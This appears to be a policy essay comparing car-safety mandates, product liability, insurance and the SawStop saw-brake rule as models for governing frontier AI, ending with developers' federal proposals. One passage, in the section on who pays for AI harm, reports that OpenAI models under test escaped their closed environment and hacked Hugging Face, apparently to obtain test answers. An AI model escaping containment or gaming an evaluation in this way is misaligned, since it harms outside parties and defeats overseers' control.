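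On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 2031. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The proposal is not final, so for now the deadline is still 2029. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which finds the delay especially puzzling because the Transportation Department is also speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, and those cars use automatic braking too.

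This episode fits Mashaw and Harfst's account of why NHTSA codifies what industry has already begun. Carmakers accepted the rules that matched their plans, and when the agency went beyond those plans, they sued and a new administration proposed a delay. The episode is weaker evidence on whether the standard was achievable. The 2025 test results partly support the carmakers, but cars that fail four years before a deadline may still pass by then. Detroit's carmakers could not meet the 1975 exhaust limits in 1972 either. Since early 2025, carmakers have also had less reason to hurry, because they have had good reason to think the rule might change.

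### Who gets left behind

Even a rule that only codifies existing practice can reach the buyers whom the market serves last. Safety equipment usually appears first in expensive cars and spreads slowly to cheap ones, as Mashaw and Harfst acknowledge. NHTSA makes a similar argument in its braking rule, where it says that only about 70% of vehicles had stability control or backup cameras while these were just part of its ratings program. This suggests that good publicity alone leaves a large minority of new cars without the equipment for some years, although we can't tell whether adoption would have stopped there, because mandates followed in both cases.

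Mashaw and Harfst think the recent mandates achieved little because NHTSA was timid, not because mandates are pointless. In their view, the agency need not wait until half of all new cars have a device before requiring it in the rest. They cite an insurance research group's finding that mandates could speed up the spread of some crash-avoidance equipment by up to six years. They also doubt that a market for safety would exist without the earlier, more forceful rules, since carmakers seldom advertised safety before 1966 and the airbag industry might have died out without NHTSA's persistence.

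A more serious problem is that codifying industry practice can spread only what companies have some reason to offer. Buyers will pay to protect themselves and their families, but much less to protect strangers. Saylor's *The Road to Transportation Justice* compares two dangers of SUVs and pickups that the Senate examined at the same 2003 hearing. Rollovers mostly kill the people inside, and within a few years NHTSA had required stability control to prevent them. Collisions with smaller cars mostly kill the people in the other car, and for those the agency accepted voluntary design standards. NHTSA later found that the voluntary standards had reduced deaths in the other car by 8% on average, but that deaths in cars hit by pickups had risen by 5%. In 2016 a pickup was still 158% more likely than a car to kill the people in a car it hit.

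Mashaw and Harfst give two examples of safety devices for which only a mandate is likely to work. Radios that let cars warn one another of a coming collision are useless to the first buyer, because no other car has one. A device that disables a driver's phone would probably save lives, but few drivers would choose it. In both cases, a regulator would have to go beyond what carmakers already do.

Codifying can also lock in a poor version of a good idea. When Congress ordered a tire-pressure warning, NHTSA at first let carmakers choose a cheap system that would miss about half the cases of low pressure. White House budget officials had favored it because it used the antilock brakes many cars already had. NHTSA estimated that the cheap system would save 79 lives a year and the better one 124. Consumer groups and tire makers sued, and in 2003 a court struck down the cheap option.

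### What a codifying rule for AI could cover

The obvious practices to codify are request filters, training on human judgments and some testing before release, all of which leading developers already use. Legislators could draft a law fairly quickly by copying good existing practice, as NHTSA did with stability control. The leading companies would have little reason to fight it, because it would mostly bind their less careful rivals.

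Such a law might achieve more for AI than for cars. A car without stability control endangers its occupants and a few people nearby, but one capable model without filters could help anyone in the world who wanted to misuse it. If nine out of ten developers filter requests for help with a biological weapon, people who want that help will go to the tenth. Forcing the last developer to follow the others could therefore do more for safety than all the voluntary adoption before it.

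The law would have to specify how well a safeguard must work, though, not just require that a model have one. Otherwise a developer could comply with a filter that stops only the crudest requests, much as a carmaker could keep its 2016 promise with brakes that slowed the car by 10 miles an hour in one easy test. Existing safety practices are also likely to be weakest where they don't attract customers. Developers would train models on human judgments anyway because it makes the models more useful, but they have less reason to delay a finished model for months of testing that mainly protects outsiders.

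A rule that codifies existing practice also cannot supply methods that nobody has developed. Requiring all developers to use today's training on human judgments would bring careless ones up to the present standard, but it would give none of them a reason to find the method that, if Leike is right, will have to replace it.

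## The case for liability and insurance instead of mandates

Supporters of product liability think courts could spread safer AI without a statute, much as Mashaw and Harfst suspect that fear of lawsuits helped spread car-safety equipment. Unlike a rule that codifies existing practice, liability gives a company a reason to keep looking for safer methods after it has matched its rivals, because it must still pay for the harm it causes. Insurers can add to the pressure by charging careless companies more. Liability also doesn't require a legislature to decide first what a safe model is.

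Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, say existing liability law would work better than new rules. In October 2026 a new presidential task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm". AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* also favors existing law, arguing that courts should hold an organization responsible for fraud, discrimination or negligence whether it came from a person or a machine, so that using AI neither excuses a company nor exposes it to extra lawsuits.

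### How damages put a price on risk

Suppose a developer can save $200 million a year by leaving out a safeguard that would cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident from 10% to 2%. If the victims can't sue, the developer gains by leaving it out. But if the developer has to compensate them, leaving it out adds $400 million a year to the damages it should expect to pay (8% of $5 billion), so the safeguard is worth buying. If somebody invents a cheaper one, the developer has a reason to switch even before a regulator learns about it.

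Liability avoids some of the problems of the car rules. The EPA needed years of hearings to find out what carmakers could do, whereas under liability law the company makes that calculation itself, using what it already knows. A president can also postpone a regulatory deadline, as Nixon did with airbags, but cannot call off the lawsuits that injured people bring in fifty states.

How strongly liability pushes companies to invent new precautions depends on which rule a court applies. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In many states, people who sue over a product's design must also show that a safer design was feasible. These requirements make ordinary lawsuits resemble a codifying mandate, because companies face penalties for leaving out known precautions but seldom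 for failing to invent new ones. Strict liability is closer to technology-forcing, since a company can avoid the cost only by preventing the harm.

Most companies insure themselves against lawsuits, and a company that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging according to risk, inspecting, and refusing to cover or pay customers who ignore their conditions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that these efforts can outweigh the moral hazard and improve safety only where something already makes companies too careless, such as too few assets to pay for an accident or overconfident managers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI but did not fund the study.

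He also finds that liability and insurance matter most when accidents hurt strangers, who can't punish a company by taking their business elsewhere. This favors liability for AI, because the worst AI accidents could harm people who have never used the model.

### What lawsuits did for car design

Until the late 1960s, American carmakers could argue that they owed nothing to people injured by the inside of a car in a crash, since nobody intends a car to crash. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when it collided head-on with another car and the impact drove the steering shaft back into his head. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that although General Motors had not caused the collision, it had to design its cars with reasonable care for what happens in a crash, because crashes are foreseeable. The company would owe damages only for injuries beyond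 those the collision would have caused in a properly designed car.

Most states came to accept this principle, known as crashworthiness, and injured people used it to sue over weak roofs, badly placed fuel tanks and missing airbags. But the effect of these suits is hard to separate from that of federal rules. For example, a federal standard limiting how far a steering column could move backward in a crash took effect in the same year as the *Larsen* decision.

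A federal rule later blocked the airbag suits. In 1992 Alexis Geier, who was wearing her seat belt, drove a 1987 Honda Accord with no airbag into a tree. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that she could not sue over the missing airbag. Elizabeth Dole's 1984 rule had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts while the technology developed, and the majority thought holding Honda liable would take that choice away. The 1966 safety Act said that complying with a federal standard did not excuse a company from ordinary liability, but the majority held that this provision did not permit suits that conflicted with the standard's purpose.

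By 2000 every new car had airbags, so the ruling mattered mainly for older cars. But a rule that Dole had meant to encourage airbags ended up protecting companies that had left them out. A lenient federal rule on AI could similarly protect companies that leave out safety measures, so anyone who wants both rules and lawsuits should ask for a law that clearly specifies which lawsuits can still be brought.

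### Insurers as inspectors

Insurers were promoting safety long before governments regulated it. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes the fire insurer Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. Steam boilers are the best industrial example. In 1866, a year after a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,700 people, engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It inspected the boilers it covered and spent more on inspections than on claims. But explosions continued, and after one killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, the state wrote its own boiler rules. Engineers then developed a national code, which insurers' inspectors helped to enforce.

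Car insurers have also influenced design by funding IIHS, the institute whose crash-test ratings many buyers consult. In 2012 it introduced a test in which just the front corner of a car strikes a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars tested earned one of the top two ratings. Carmakers soon redesigned their cars without any change in the law. But some strengthened only the driver's side, the side tested, so IIHS later added a passenger-side test. Ratings get quick results from companies that care about their reputation, but those companies may improve only what the raters measure.

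The ratings also depend partly on a mandate. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) notes that Massachusetts made drivers carry liability insurance in 1927 and that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Because this coverage makes insurers pay for so many crashes, they want safer cars.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers often act as regulators, because they must judge how likely a harm is and which precautions are worth paying for. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 with examples of insurers who charged too little to win customers, failed to work together, or helped customers limit their liability through superficial compliance and concealing information. Both sides rely mostly on case studies, which show that insurers can improve safety but not how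 often they do.

Insurance against computer attacks is the most relevant recent case, and its record is poor. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found in 2025 that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage instead of security, and seldom enforced their own requirements. They also routinely reimbursed the ransoms that customers paid to hackers, which may have encouraged more attacks. Allen accepts this record but blames it on the lack of common standards, shared data on attacks and ways to check a customer's security. This explanation is reasonable, but AI insurers also lack all three.

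### Whether liability produces invention

In theory, liability can either encourage research or discourage it. In a 1993 study, the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared what manufacturers paid for liability insurance with what they spent on research. At the average level of liability, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, but very high costs lowered it. This pattern fits the theory, although the industries that attract lawsuits differ from others in many ways that could also affect research.

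Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found more direct evidence in medicine. When American states limited what patients could win in lawsuits against doctors and hospitals, patents for medical devices fell, mostly among inventors in those states. A likely reason is that doctors who were less afraid of being sued had less reason to use devices that made treatment safer.

In a later study, Galasso and Luo found the opposite effect when liability fell on a supplier. Vitek went bankrupt around 1990 after its jaw implants failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers, and patents on implants fell by about a third compared with patents on other medical devices. The companies that rent computers to AI developers resemble DuPont in having large assets and little control over the finished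 product. If victims could sue them whenever a small developer went bankrupt, some might stop serving small developers.

### The limit set by a firm's assets

Liability deters too little when an accident could cost more than the company owns. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof" problem. If an AI system had a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected cost would be $10 billion a year, and any safeguard that removed the risk for less would be worth buying. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected cost would be only $1 billion a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion a year on a safeguard that prevented $10 billion a year in expected harm.

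As Trout explains, the cost of safety to a company is slightly offset because the company might otherwise have lost that money to its victims. With a 0.1% chance of disaster, though, this saves the company only about $1 million for every $1 billion it spends.

One remedy is to make companies buy insurance. Texas in effect did this in the early 2000s, when it required oil and gas producers to post bonds that would cover their environmental obligations if they went bankrupt. The economist Judson Boomhower found that about 6% of producers left the business immediately, most of them small firms with poor environmental records. Environmental damage fell sharply, while the largest producers, who could already afford to pay for their accidents, pumped as much as before. This is strong evidence that compulsory insurance works on companies with few assets.

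Insurance would have much less effect on the largest AI companies. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage, which Alphabet or Microsoft could pay from its own resources. In the $10 trillion example, an insurer with a $20 billion limit would expect to pay out only $20 million a year. The developer would hardly notice if the insurer raised or lowered its price according to the developer's safety. An insurer could still do some good by inspecting the company and refusing to cover it, which Trout thinks could correct founders' overconfidence. But the company would then be responding to the insurer's conditions, much as it would to a regulator's, rather than to the price of the risk.

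Lawsuits also tend to work poorly for the largest possible losses. Victims of a disaster on this scale might be unable to show whose model caused it, and nobody can compensate the dead. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, writing in Lawfare in 2024, argue that lawsuits are a useful but secondary way to govern frontier AI, and that governments forced to choose between lawsuits and regulation should probably choose regulation.

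### Who pays when an AI system does harm

In July 2026, OpenAI tested some models' hacking ability in a closed environment with their safeguards switched off. According to Allen, the models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to improve the wider community's defenses, but OpenAI had not agreed by September.

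No user had asked for the attack, so the case against the developer is about as clear as anyone could expect. Usually the model's developer, its host, the business that adapts it and the user all have some influence on what it does. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls the choice between strict liability and negligence a core dispute. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to prove that a developer had been careless, while the industry is still working out what careful development means.

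Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, disagrees and thinks the law should treat developing frontier AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Courts already apply strict liability to these activities, like blasting with dynamite, which are uncommon and create large risks for other people even when everyone is careful. The risk to strangers fits this description well, but more than a billion people now use AI, so a court might not accept that it is uncommon. One could reply that building the most capable models, as opposed to using them, is still rare.

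Developers may also argue that what a model writes is speech, or that it is covered by Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* reports that at least one court has suggested AI outputs may not be speech. Fault can also be easier to prove than it seems. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

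Lawsuits are going ahead anyway. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its driving software and awarded more than $240 million, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026). Axios reports that OpenAI faces about a dozen suits over deaths and other harms. In Europe, updated product liability rules that apply from December 2026 treat software as a product.

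Contracts shift much of the remaining risk to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for copyright claims but not for deaths, discrimination or hacking. People who haven't agreed to the terms may still sue OpenAI. But if a business has to compensate its own customers for a model's mistake, it may recover very little from the developer, and the developer then has less reason to prevent the next one.

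### Insurers pull back

Insurers have so far responded to AI mostly by refusing to cover it. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers filed to exclude AI from policies in 2026, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose coverage just because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

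AI developers can't buy nearly as much insurance as they would like. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that, at $1.5 billion, and Anthropic's insurance did not pay for all of it. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned investors a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover.

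The insurers have good reasons to be cautious. They normally rely on accidents being independent, so that premiums from the many customers who have no accident cover the claims of the few who do. But a fault in one widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also can't tell what a typical claim will cost. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misled a passenger, while the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used AI to imitate its executives. And because insurers can't see how carefully a customer uses AI, the riskiest customers may be the most eager to buy.

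The market may recover. Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, another expert on insurance law, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI will turn out to be exaggerated or unfounded. Insurers are already paying some claims under existing policies, and several companies now sell cover specifically for AI. AIUC, for example, insures customers only if they pass an audit that outside testers repeat every quarter, which is the kind of check that supporters of insurance hope insurers will require. But the limits on these new policies are only $25 million to $50 million. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and an AI market that took as long would mature in the 2040s.

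For now, insurers are putting little pressure on AI developers to be safe. Their exclusions remove a business's coverage whether the model it uses is well tested or recklessly built, so they discourage businesses from using AI at all.

### Making developers pay for one another

Developers could get around the shortage of cover by insuring themselves jointly. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would have money at stake in the others' accidents, so the mutual would have reason to enforce standards, review incidents and fund safety research for all its members. According to Trout's earlier study, a single insurer might do better than several because it would keep more of the benefit from its research and no rival could win customers by asking fewer questions.

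Trout doesn't expect developers to form such a body on their own. He recommends a law that makes them insure against catastrophes and forbids them to rely on "captives", which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives. A captive moves money within one company, so no outsider has a reason to inspect the company.

Benjamin Gil Friedman goes further in Lawfare, proposing that when one developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, the others must pay the rest. If five developers each had $1 trillion, victims of the $10 trillion accident could recover up to $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. The industry's expected cost would rise from $1 billion to $5 billion a year, still only half the true figure. Friedman argues in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) that every firm would then gain by developing and widely sharing tools that make models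 safer.

The carmakers' agreement on smog controls, which ended in a Justice Department lawsuit, is a reason to be careful with both ideas. Developers who pay for one another's accidents would have a stronger reason to improve safety than the carmakers did. But they would also have an excuse to meet, agree on an easy standard and make it hard for newcomers to join. The government would need to watch the mutual closely, and perhaps appoint some of the people who set its standards.

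### Near misses and government backstops

Another reply, which Weil has proposed, is to charge companies punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's actual loss) for accidents that could easily have been much worse. In the earlier example, the company would not have to pay $9 billion of the $10 billion expected cost. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 10% chance each year of causing a smaller accident that serves as a warning. A court could make up the difference by charging the company $90 billion for each smaller accident, which a company worth $1 trillion could pay.

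The arithmetic works, but American courts could hardly make such an award today. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual loss would be constitutional. The Hugging Face break-in did little measurable damage, so even nine times the loss would be a small sum. A jury would also have to estimate how likely the accident was to become a catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about that.

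Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests a statute that follows the example of nuclear power. It would make developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and require them to insure against that liability. The statute could define these events in advance, but courts or officials would still have to decide which near misses came close enough to catastrophe to count.

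Governments can also back private insurers. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear operator buys its own insurance, the whole industry shares losses above that amount, and the federal government backs both. An industry group that included AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI outlined an AI version in July 2026. Each company would be responsible for roughly the first $500 million, and an industry fund would cover losses up to the low tens of billions. Allen objects that there are only about a hundred reactors, all in known places, while businesses use AI models everywhere. This is a fair objection to covering every business that uses AI, but a weaker one to covering only developers, because there are fewer frontier developers than reactors.

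The bigger problem is that a backstop protects developers from the cost of their own mistakes. Trout proposes that the government charge developers for the backstop according to their risk, in effect a tax on danger. In the example, a company would pay about $9 billion a year for the part of the risk that it can't cover itself, and less if it became safer. This would fully restore the missing incentive, but officials would have to know how dangerous each company's models were, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that they could make a start, since the federal government has for years had insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks. Charging on the basis of such estimates would at least be better than charging nothing.

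Compulsory insurance, shared liability, large penalties for near misses and a priced backstop would all need new legislation. Bessent and Sacks may be right that existing law can handle ordinary accidents, where the company can afford to pay and a court can identify the cause. But existing law can't give companies the incentive to prevent the catastrophes that worry people most about frontier AI.

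### What the bills would do to lawsuits

Several recent bills would reduce developers' liability. They build on the idea that governments should license private organizations to check AI systems and give some protection in court to companies that pass. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version in which certified developers could not be sued under tort law, which covers most accidents, when customers misuse their models. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the approach, turned it into model legislation and paid for Allen's study.

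| Proposal | Status | Effect on lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Failed in 2026 | A certified developer would have gained a shield from tort liability |
| Ohio, HB 628 | In committee as of August 2026 | Courts would presume that a certified company is not liable for the risks checked |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Law, with a pilot from July 2027 | A certificate counts as evidence in the company's favor |

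To overcome the Ohio presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had deliberately done wrong, misled the checkers or hidden a serious risk that it found later. A developer that was merely careless would escape liability. Developers would therefore lose most of their incentive to do more than the certificate required, and that incentive is the main advantage liability has over a codifying rule.

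LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually choose and pay the organizations that certify them. It argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a risk. Allen replies that the certifiers would need a public license and that, under the Ohio and Connecticut legislation, their staff could not own shares in the companies they certify. Those rules would prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but a certifier would still know that it might lose a customer if it wrote a strict report.

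Connecticut's version seems the safest of the three. It rewards a company for submitting to outside checks, but a jury can still decide that a certified company should have done more.

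## The case that mandates serve the firms that own the technology

Certifiers could make money from a safety law, and so could a company that already owns the safer technology, if the law makes its rivals buy that technology or match it. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs when it expected to sell the substitutes, General Motors opposed a freeze on exhaust limits after investing in catalytic converters, and Volvo hoped that cleaner cars would win it American customers. Supporters of technology-forcing see these companies as useful allies, but skeptics suspect that governments passed the rules the companies wanted and that any gain in public safety was incidental.

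### How a company can profit from a rule that costs it money

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called raising rivals' costs. A company can profit from a rule that makes its own product more expensive if the rule makes competing products even more expensive. It doesn't have to sell at a loss, as it would in a price war, and its rivals don't have to leave the market.

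Suppose two companies make identical products for $10 each, and competition keeps the price at about $10, so neither makes a profit. A safety rule then raises costs by $1 a unit for the leader, which already has the technology, and by $3 for its rival. The leader can now charge just under $13, take every sale and earn nearly $2 on each. With more competitors, the price might rise by only $2, but the leader would still gain $1 a unit and the rival would lose $1. If part of the rival's extra cost is a fee for the leader's patent, the leader also collects that fee.

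The rule may still be a good one. If each unsafe product does $5 of harm to strangers, spending $1 to $3 to prevent it is worthwhile, whoever profits. But the leader would want the same rule if the harm were only 50 cents, so its support is weak evidence that the rule is worth its cost.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in the same year how such rules win political support. Laws that close liquor stores on Sundays please Baptists, who disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers, who get the day's trade to themselves. The Baptists supply the public argument, so the bootleggers hardly need to make one. Moral campaigners often care most about getting a law passed, while commercial interests care about its details, so that is where to look for their influence. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described such an alliance behind the 1977 clean-air amendments.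 Environmentalists and producers of high-sulfur eastern coal backed a rule that in effect made new power plants install scrubbers, even where burning low-sulfur western coal would have been cheaper.

### SawStop and its rivals

The table saw is a good case for skeptics, because one small company owned the safety device, asked the government to require it and sued a competitor that built its own. The user of a table saw pushes wood into a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface. About 49,000 Americans a year need medical treatment after touching the blade, and about 9% of the injuries are amputations, according to *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposal by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

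In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a brake for table saws. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. A finger changes the signal far more than dry wood does, and the change triggers a brake that stops the blade within milliseconds, while its momentum carries it below the table. Gass offered the brake to the big toolmakers, but none put it on a saw. In April 2003 he and his partners in their company, SawStop, petitioned CPSC to require protection against blade injuries on table saws. Saws with the brake went on sale the following year.

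The established toolmakers objected mainly to the price. In 2023 the cheapest table saws cost about $130, while SawStop's cheapest was $900. CPSC itself expected the least expensive saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and some firms to leave the market. *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, from the Power Tool Institute, a trade association whose members sell about 80% of the country's table saws, warns that small manufacturers might go out of business. The institute estimated that redesign and retooling would cost each manufacturer $2 million to $10 million. Gass, who like the institute's members had money at stake, said that SawStop had spent about $200,000 on tooling for its first large saw and $700,000 for its first small one.

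The toolmakers also argued that newer blade guards, which the voluntary industry standard has required since 2010, were already working. CPSC's own study of injuries in 2017 supported this claim, finding that the risk was about seven times as high on saws without the newer guards. But emergency rooms treated about 30,000 blade injuries in 2021, when most saws had the new guards, compared with about 30,100 in 2010. Many users also take the guards off. CPSC gave more weight to the injury trend, which seems reasonable, although the number of saws in use had also grown by about 16%.

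The monopoly objection was harder to answer. Bosch had developed a saw that used a small explosive charge to drop the blade. In 2015 SawStop asked the U.S. International Trade Commission to block its import, and in January 2017 the commission found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents and barred Bosch from importing and selling the saw. CPSC proposed its rule less than four months later.

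CPSC had chosen a performance standard. When a probe standing in for a finger moved toward the blade at one meter per second, the saw could cut no more than 3.5 millimeters into it, a depth that would spare nerves and arteries. Any device that passed the test would comply, so the rule did not formally favor any company. In CPSC's tests the SawStop cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimeters deep and the Bosch 1.8 to 2.5. Bosch's device met the standard, but Bosch still could not sell it. By 2023 the only alternative to SawStop on the American market was an option on a saw that cost more than $25,000. CPSC conceded that the technology's owners might have considerable market power for a time, but hoped that three years of lead time would bring in competitors.

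SawStop's brake also changed what injured people could argue in court. Carlos Osorio badly injured his hand on a Ryobi saw that had no such brake, and in 2010 a federal jury in Boston awarded him $1.5 million from the saw's maker, One World Technologies. Gass testified for Osorio as an expert. The company argued that the case would condemn a whole category of affordable saws, but an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2011. In another case, Ryobi's lawyers told the jury that the lawsuit was part of a scheme with Gass to force toolmakers to license his brake. Ryobi won, but in 2013 an appeals court ordered a new trial, partly because of that argument.

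CPSC opened a formal rulemaking in 2011, proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023, but never made it final. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), from the federal office that represents small businesses, called its analysis of the effect on small firms deficient. In August 2025, under new leadership, CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) announced the end of the proposal. The statement also criticized rules that give "unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". (A German company, Tooltechnic Systems, had bought SawStop in 2017.)

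The following month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also called for dropping the proposal, saying that it would make manufacturers use one company's patented technology. The National Consumers League replied that the technology "prevents injuries" and that the rule was neutral between technologies (Adams, *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*). The League was right about the rule's wording, but the FTC had a point about its likely effect, at least until the patents ran out. CPSC formally withdrew the proposal on September 29, 2025, more than 22 years after the petition (Federal Register, 2025). It would need to publish a new proposal to try again.

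### When an interested company is right

Somebody has to prove that companies can meet a standard, and a company with nothing to gain will seldom pay for the proof. SawStop gave CPSC data on more than 7,000 occasions when its brake had fired, none of which ended in a severe injury. Gass also supplied the estimate of how fast hands move toward the blade. Relying on one company for such evidence could easily mislead a regulator, so CPSC's staff ran their own tests. Because critics doubted that light saws could withstand the brake's force, the staff fitted a SawStop brake to a 33-pound battery-powered saw. The blade stopped, and the saw jumped about an inch without damage.

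SawStop's gain also looks small compared with the public's. CPSC estimated that the rule would bring net benefits of at least $1.28 billion a year. Its highest recent estimate of annual shipments is 995,000 saws. If SawStop had collected $100 on each, it would have earned about $100 million a year, less than a tenth of the estimated net benefits. It could have made more by raising the prices of its own saws, but the public benefits would still have far exceeded its profits unless CPSC's estimate was badly wrong.

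A company that stands to gain from a mandate can also split its industry's opposition, as General Motors did over exhaust limits. SawStop failed to do this. Bosch might also have gained from a mandate, since it was the one big toolmaker with a device that could comply. SawStop protected its patents by getting Bosch's saw barred, but it probably lost its most useful potential ally.

### Limiting the private gain

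CPSC cannot license patents or control prices, so it could not make the brake available to toolmakers on reasonable terms. Congress had dealt with this problem in the Clean Air Act of 1970. That law lets a court, at the Attorney General's request, order a patent owner to license technology that others need to meet certain standards, if they have no reasonable alternative and competition would suffer without the license.

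In February 2024 SawStop offered to give up an important patent, due to expire in 2033, once the rule took effect. The offer answered much of the monopoly objection, though SawStop held other patents. But it came 21 years after the petition, when opposition had hardened. A regulator could ask for a commitment on patents at the start, as many technical standards bodies do when they ask patent owners to promise fair and reasonable license terms.

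Even a performance standard can enrich a firm whose patents cover every practical way of meeting it. Regulators should check whether at least two independently owned methods can meet the standard. They should also set a deadline and order licensing if no second method appears by then, rather than wait for one as California did with its early smog rule.

The small-business office suggested letting toolmakers keep selling ordinary saws as long as they also offered one with a brake. That would preserve buyers' choice and weaken SawStop's hold on the market. But it would do little to protect people who buy the cheapest saw, and more careful buyers could already choose a SawStop.

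### What the AI companies propose

Large AI developers can't profit from a mandate in quite the way SawStop could. They have published the basic method of training models on human judgments, for example, and nobody collects a royalty on it. A mandate would favor them mostly because of their size. If testing and auditing a model cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with $100 million would pay 20%.

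In June 2026 the three leading American developers each published proposals for federal law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came first, followed by a framework from Anthropic (2026) and then Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Two of the proposals define who must comply partly by the number of calculations used to train a model.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
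|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of the most capable models, with no figure given | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁵ calculations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | Developers of frontier models, at first those trained with 10²⁶ calculations |
| Who checks | A federal center before release, and private auditors every year | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | Private auditors, who report to an industry-funded regulator |
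| Power to block a model | No | Yes, as one option for legislators | Not spelled out |
| State laws | Congress should override those on the same risks | Congress should override them only with an equally rigorous federal law | The federal government should lead |

OpenAI wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models and recommend changes. The center could not stop a release, and developers could go ahead without penalty if it missed its deadline. This suits a company that releases models often and improves them in use. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, which would exclude developers without one from the government market. But it accepts compulsory testing and annual audits, and says developers should not get blanket protection from lawsuits.

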